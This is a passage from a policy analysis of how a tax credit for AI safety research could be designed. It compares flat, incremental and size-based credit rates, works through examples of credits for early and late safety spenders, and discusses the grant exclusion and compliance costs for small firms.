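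Grants also reduce the credit available to small safety organisations, because Section 41 excludes research to the extent that someone else funds it through a grant or contract. If charitable grants paid for $3 million of the start-up's $4 million of research, only $1 million would qualify, and its regular credit would fall from $400,000 to $100,000. The exclusion stops the government from subsidising costs the company didn't bear, but a start-up that relies on grants would get little from the credit even if Congress made it refundable.

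### Which labs each design favours

A flat 10% credit offers new and established labs the same rate. A start-up that spends $4 million on safety research earns a $400,000 credit, and an established lab that spends $100 million earns a $10 million credit. If the credit isn't refundable, it favors companies that owe enough tax to use it, which will usually be the established ones.

An incremental credit that gives newcomers a zero base favours start-ups, at least until their base rises. The ASC has a low starting rate, so it slightly favours labs with large teams.

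Past spending can also affect how much credit large labs receive, even if their future spending is the same. Suppose two labs will each spend $100 million a year on safety for the next five years and have average receipts of $5 billion. The early lab has spent $100 million a year for some time, while the late lab spent $10 million in each of the last three years. The table shows how much each would receive over the five years if it could use every credit immediately.

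| Rule | Early lab | Late lab |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of all spending | $50 million | $50 million |
| 20% above 1% of receipts | $50 million | $50 million |
| ASC formula | $35 million | $47.6 million |
| 20% above the three-year average | None | $36 million |
| 25% of all spending, if it exceeds last year's | None | $25 million |
| 20% above a fixed base from last year | None | $90 million |

Every design that uses past safety spending gives more credit to labs that started safety research late. Cowx describes the same problem in the general research credit as a penalty for highly innovative firms, because companies with consistently high research spending get less than those that increase it from a low level.

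A supporter of incremental credits could answer that the credit is meant to work this way, since the late lab is adding $90 million a year of safety research while the early lab is adding none. Under the fixed base, both labs would also earn a credit of 20 cents on the next dollar they spend, so the early lab has just as much reason to expand.

This outcome is good if the credit caused the late lab's growth. But a lab that neglected safety may be catching up because its customers or a new law require it to, and taxpayers would be giving it $90 million for doing what its competitor did at its own expense. A base year before either lab had a safety team would treat them equally. Each would then collect $20 million a year, the same as under a 20% volume-based credit.

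The ASC's start-up rule produces an odder result for labs that start safety research late. If a lab had spent $100,000 on safety in each of the last three years, its ASC on $100 million of spending this year would be almost $14 million. A lab that had spent nothing in those years would get a 6% credit, or $6 million. Congress could remove this gap by applying the same formula to labs with no past safety spending and counting the missing years as zero. But a new company would then get a credit of 14% of its spending in its first year, more than twice what it gets now.

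### Whether small firms should get a higher rate

The best argument for a higher rate for small firms is that they respond more strongly to research credits. Appelt and colleagues estimate that a 30% volume-based credit for small firms would generate about 94 cents of new research per dollar of lost tax revenue, compared with about 29 cents for a 10% credit for large firms. These estimates are for research in general, so safety start-ups could respond differently.

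Claiming the credit also costs small firms more relative to what they receive. The Congressional Research Service says compliance is especially hard for them and cites a study finding that compliance costs reduce use of the credit. Cowx reports that the risk of IRS scrutiny discourages firms from claiming and lowers their research spending. For tax years beginning after 2025, the IRS generally requires claimants to break down their research by product or process, covering at least 80% of spending or the 50 largest items. Start-up founders may have to do this work themselves, while a frontier lab can give it to its tax department.

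But small firms, like universities and nonprofits, often lack the computing power and access to models that frontier labs have. A dollar of credit could therefore reduce risk more at a frontier lab, even if it adds less research spending there. The case for supporting start-ups is stronger in areas such as monitoring software and outside testing, where one company can sell the same tool to several labs.

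A size limit also penalises growth. If small companies earned 30% and others 10%, a start-up with $10 million of safety spending would lose $2 million a year when it crossed the limit. The company might delay a sale or split a contract to stay below the limit. Congress could avoid this by giving every company 30% on its first $10 million of safety spending and 10% on the rest. Each large lab would then receive an extra $2 million a year with no greater incentive to expand its research, because its additional spending would still earn 10%. The extra cost would be small if only a few frontier labs claimed the credit, but could reach hundreds of millions of dollars a year if hundreds of large software companies also did.
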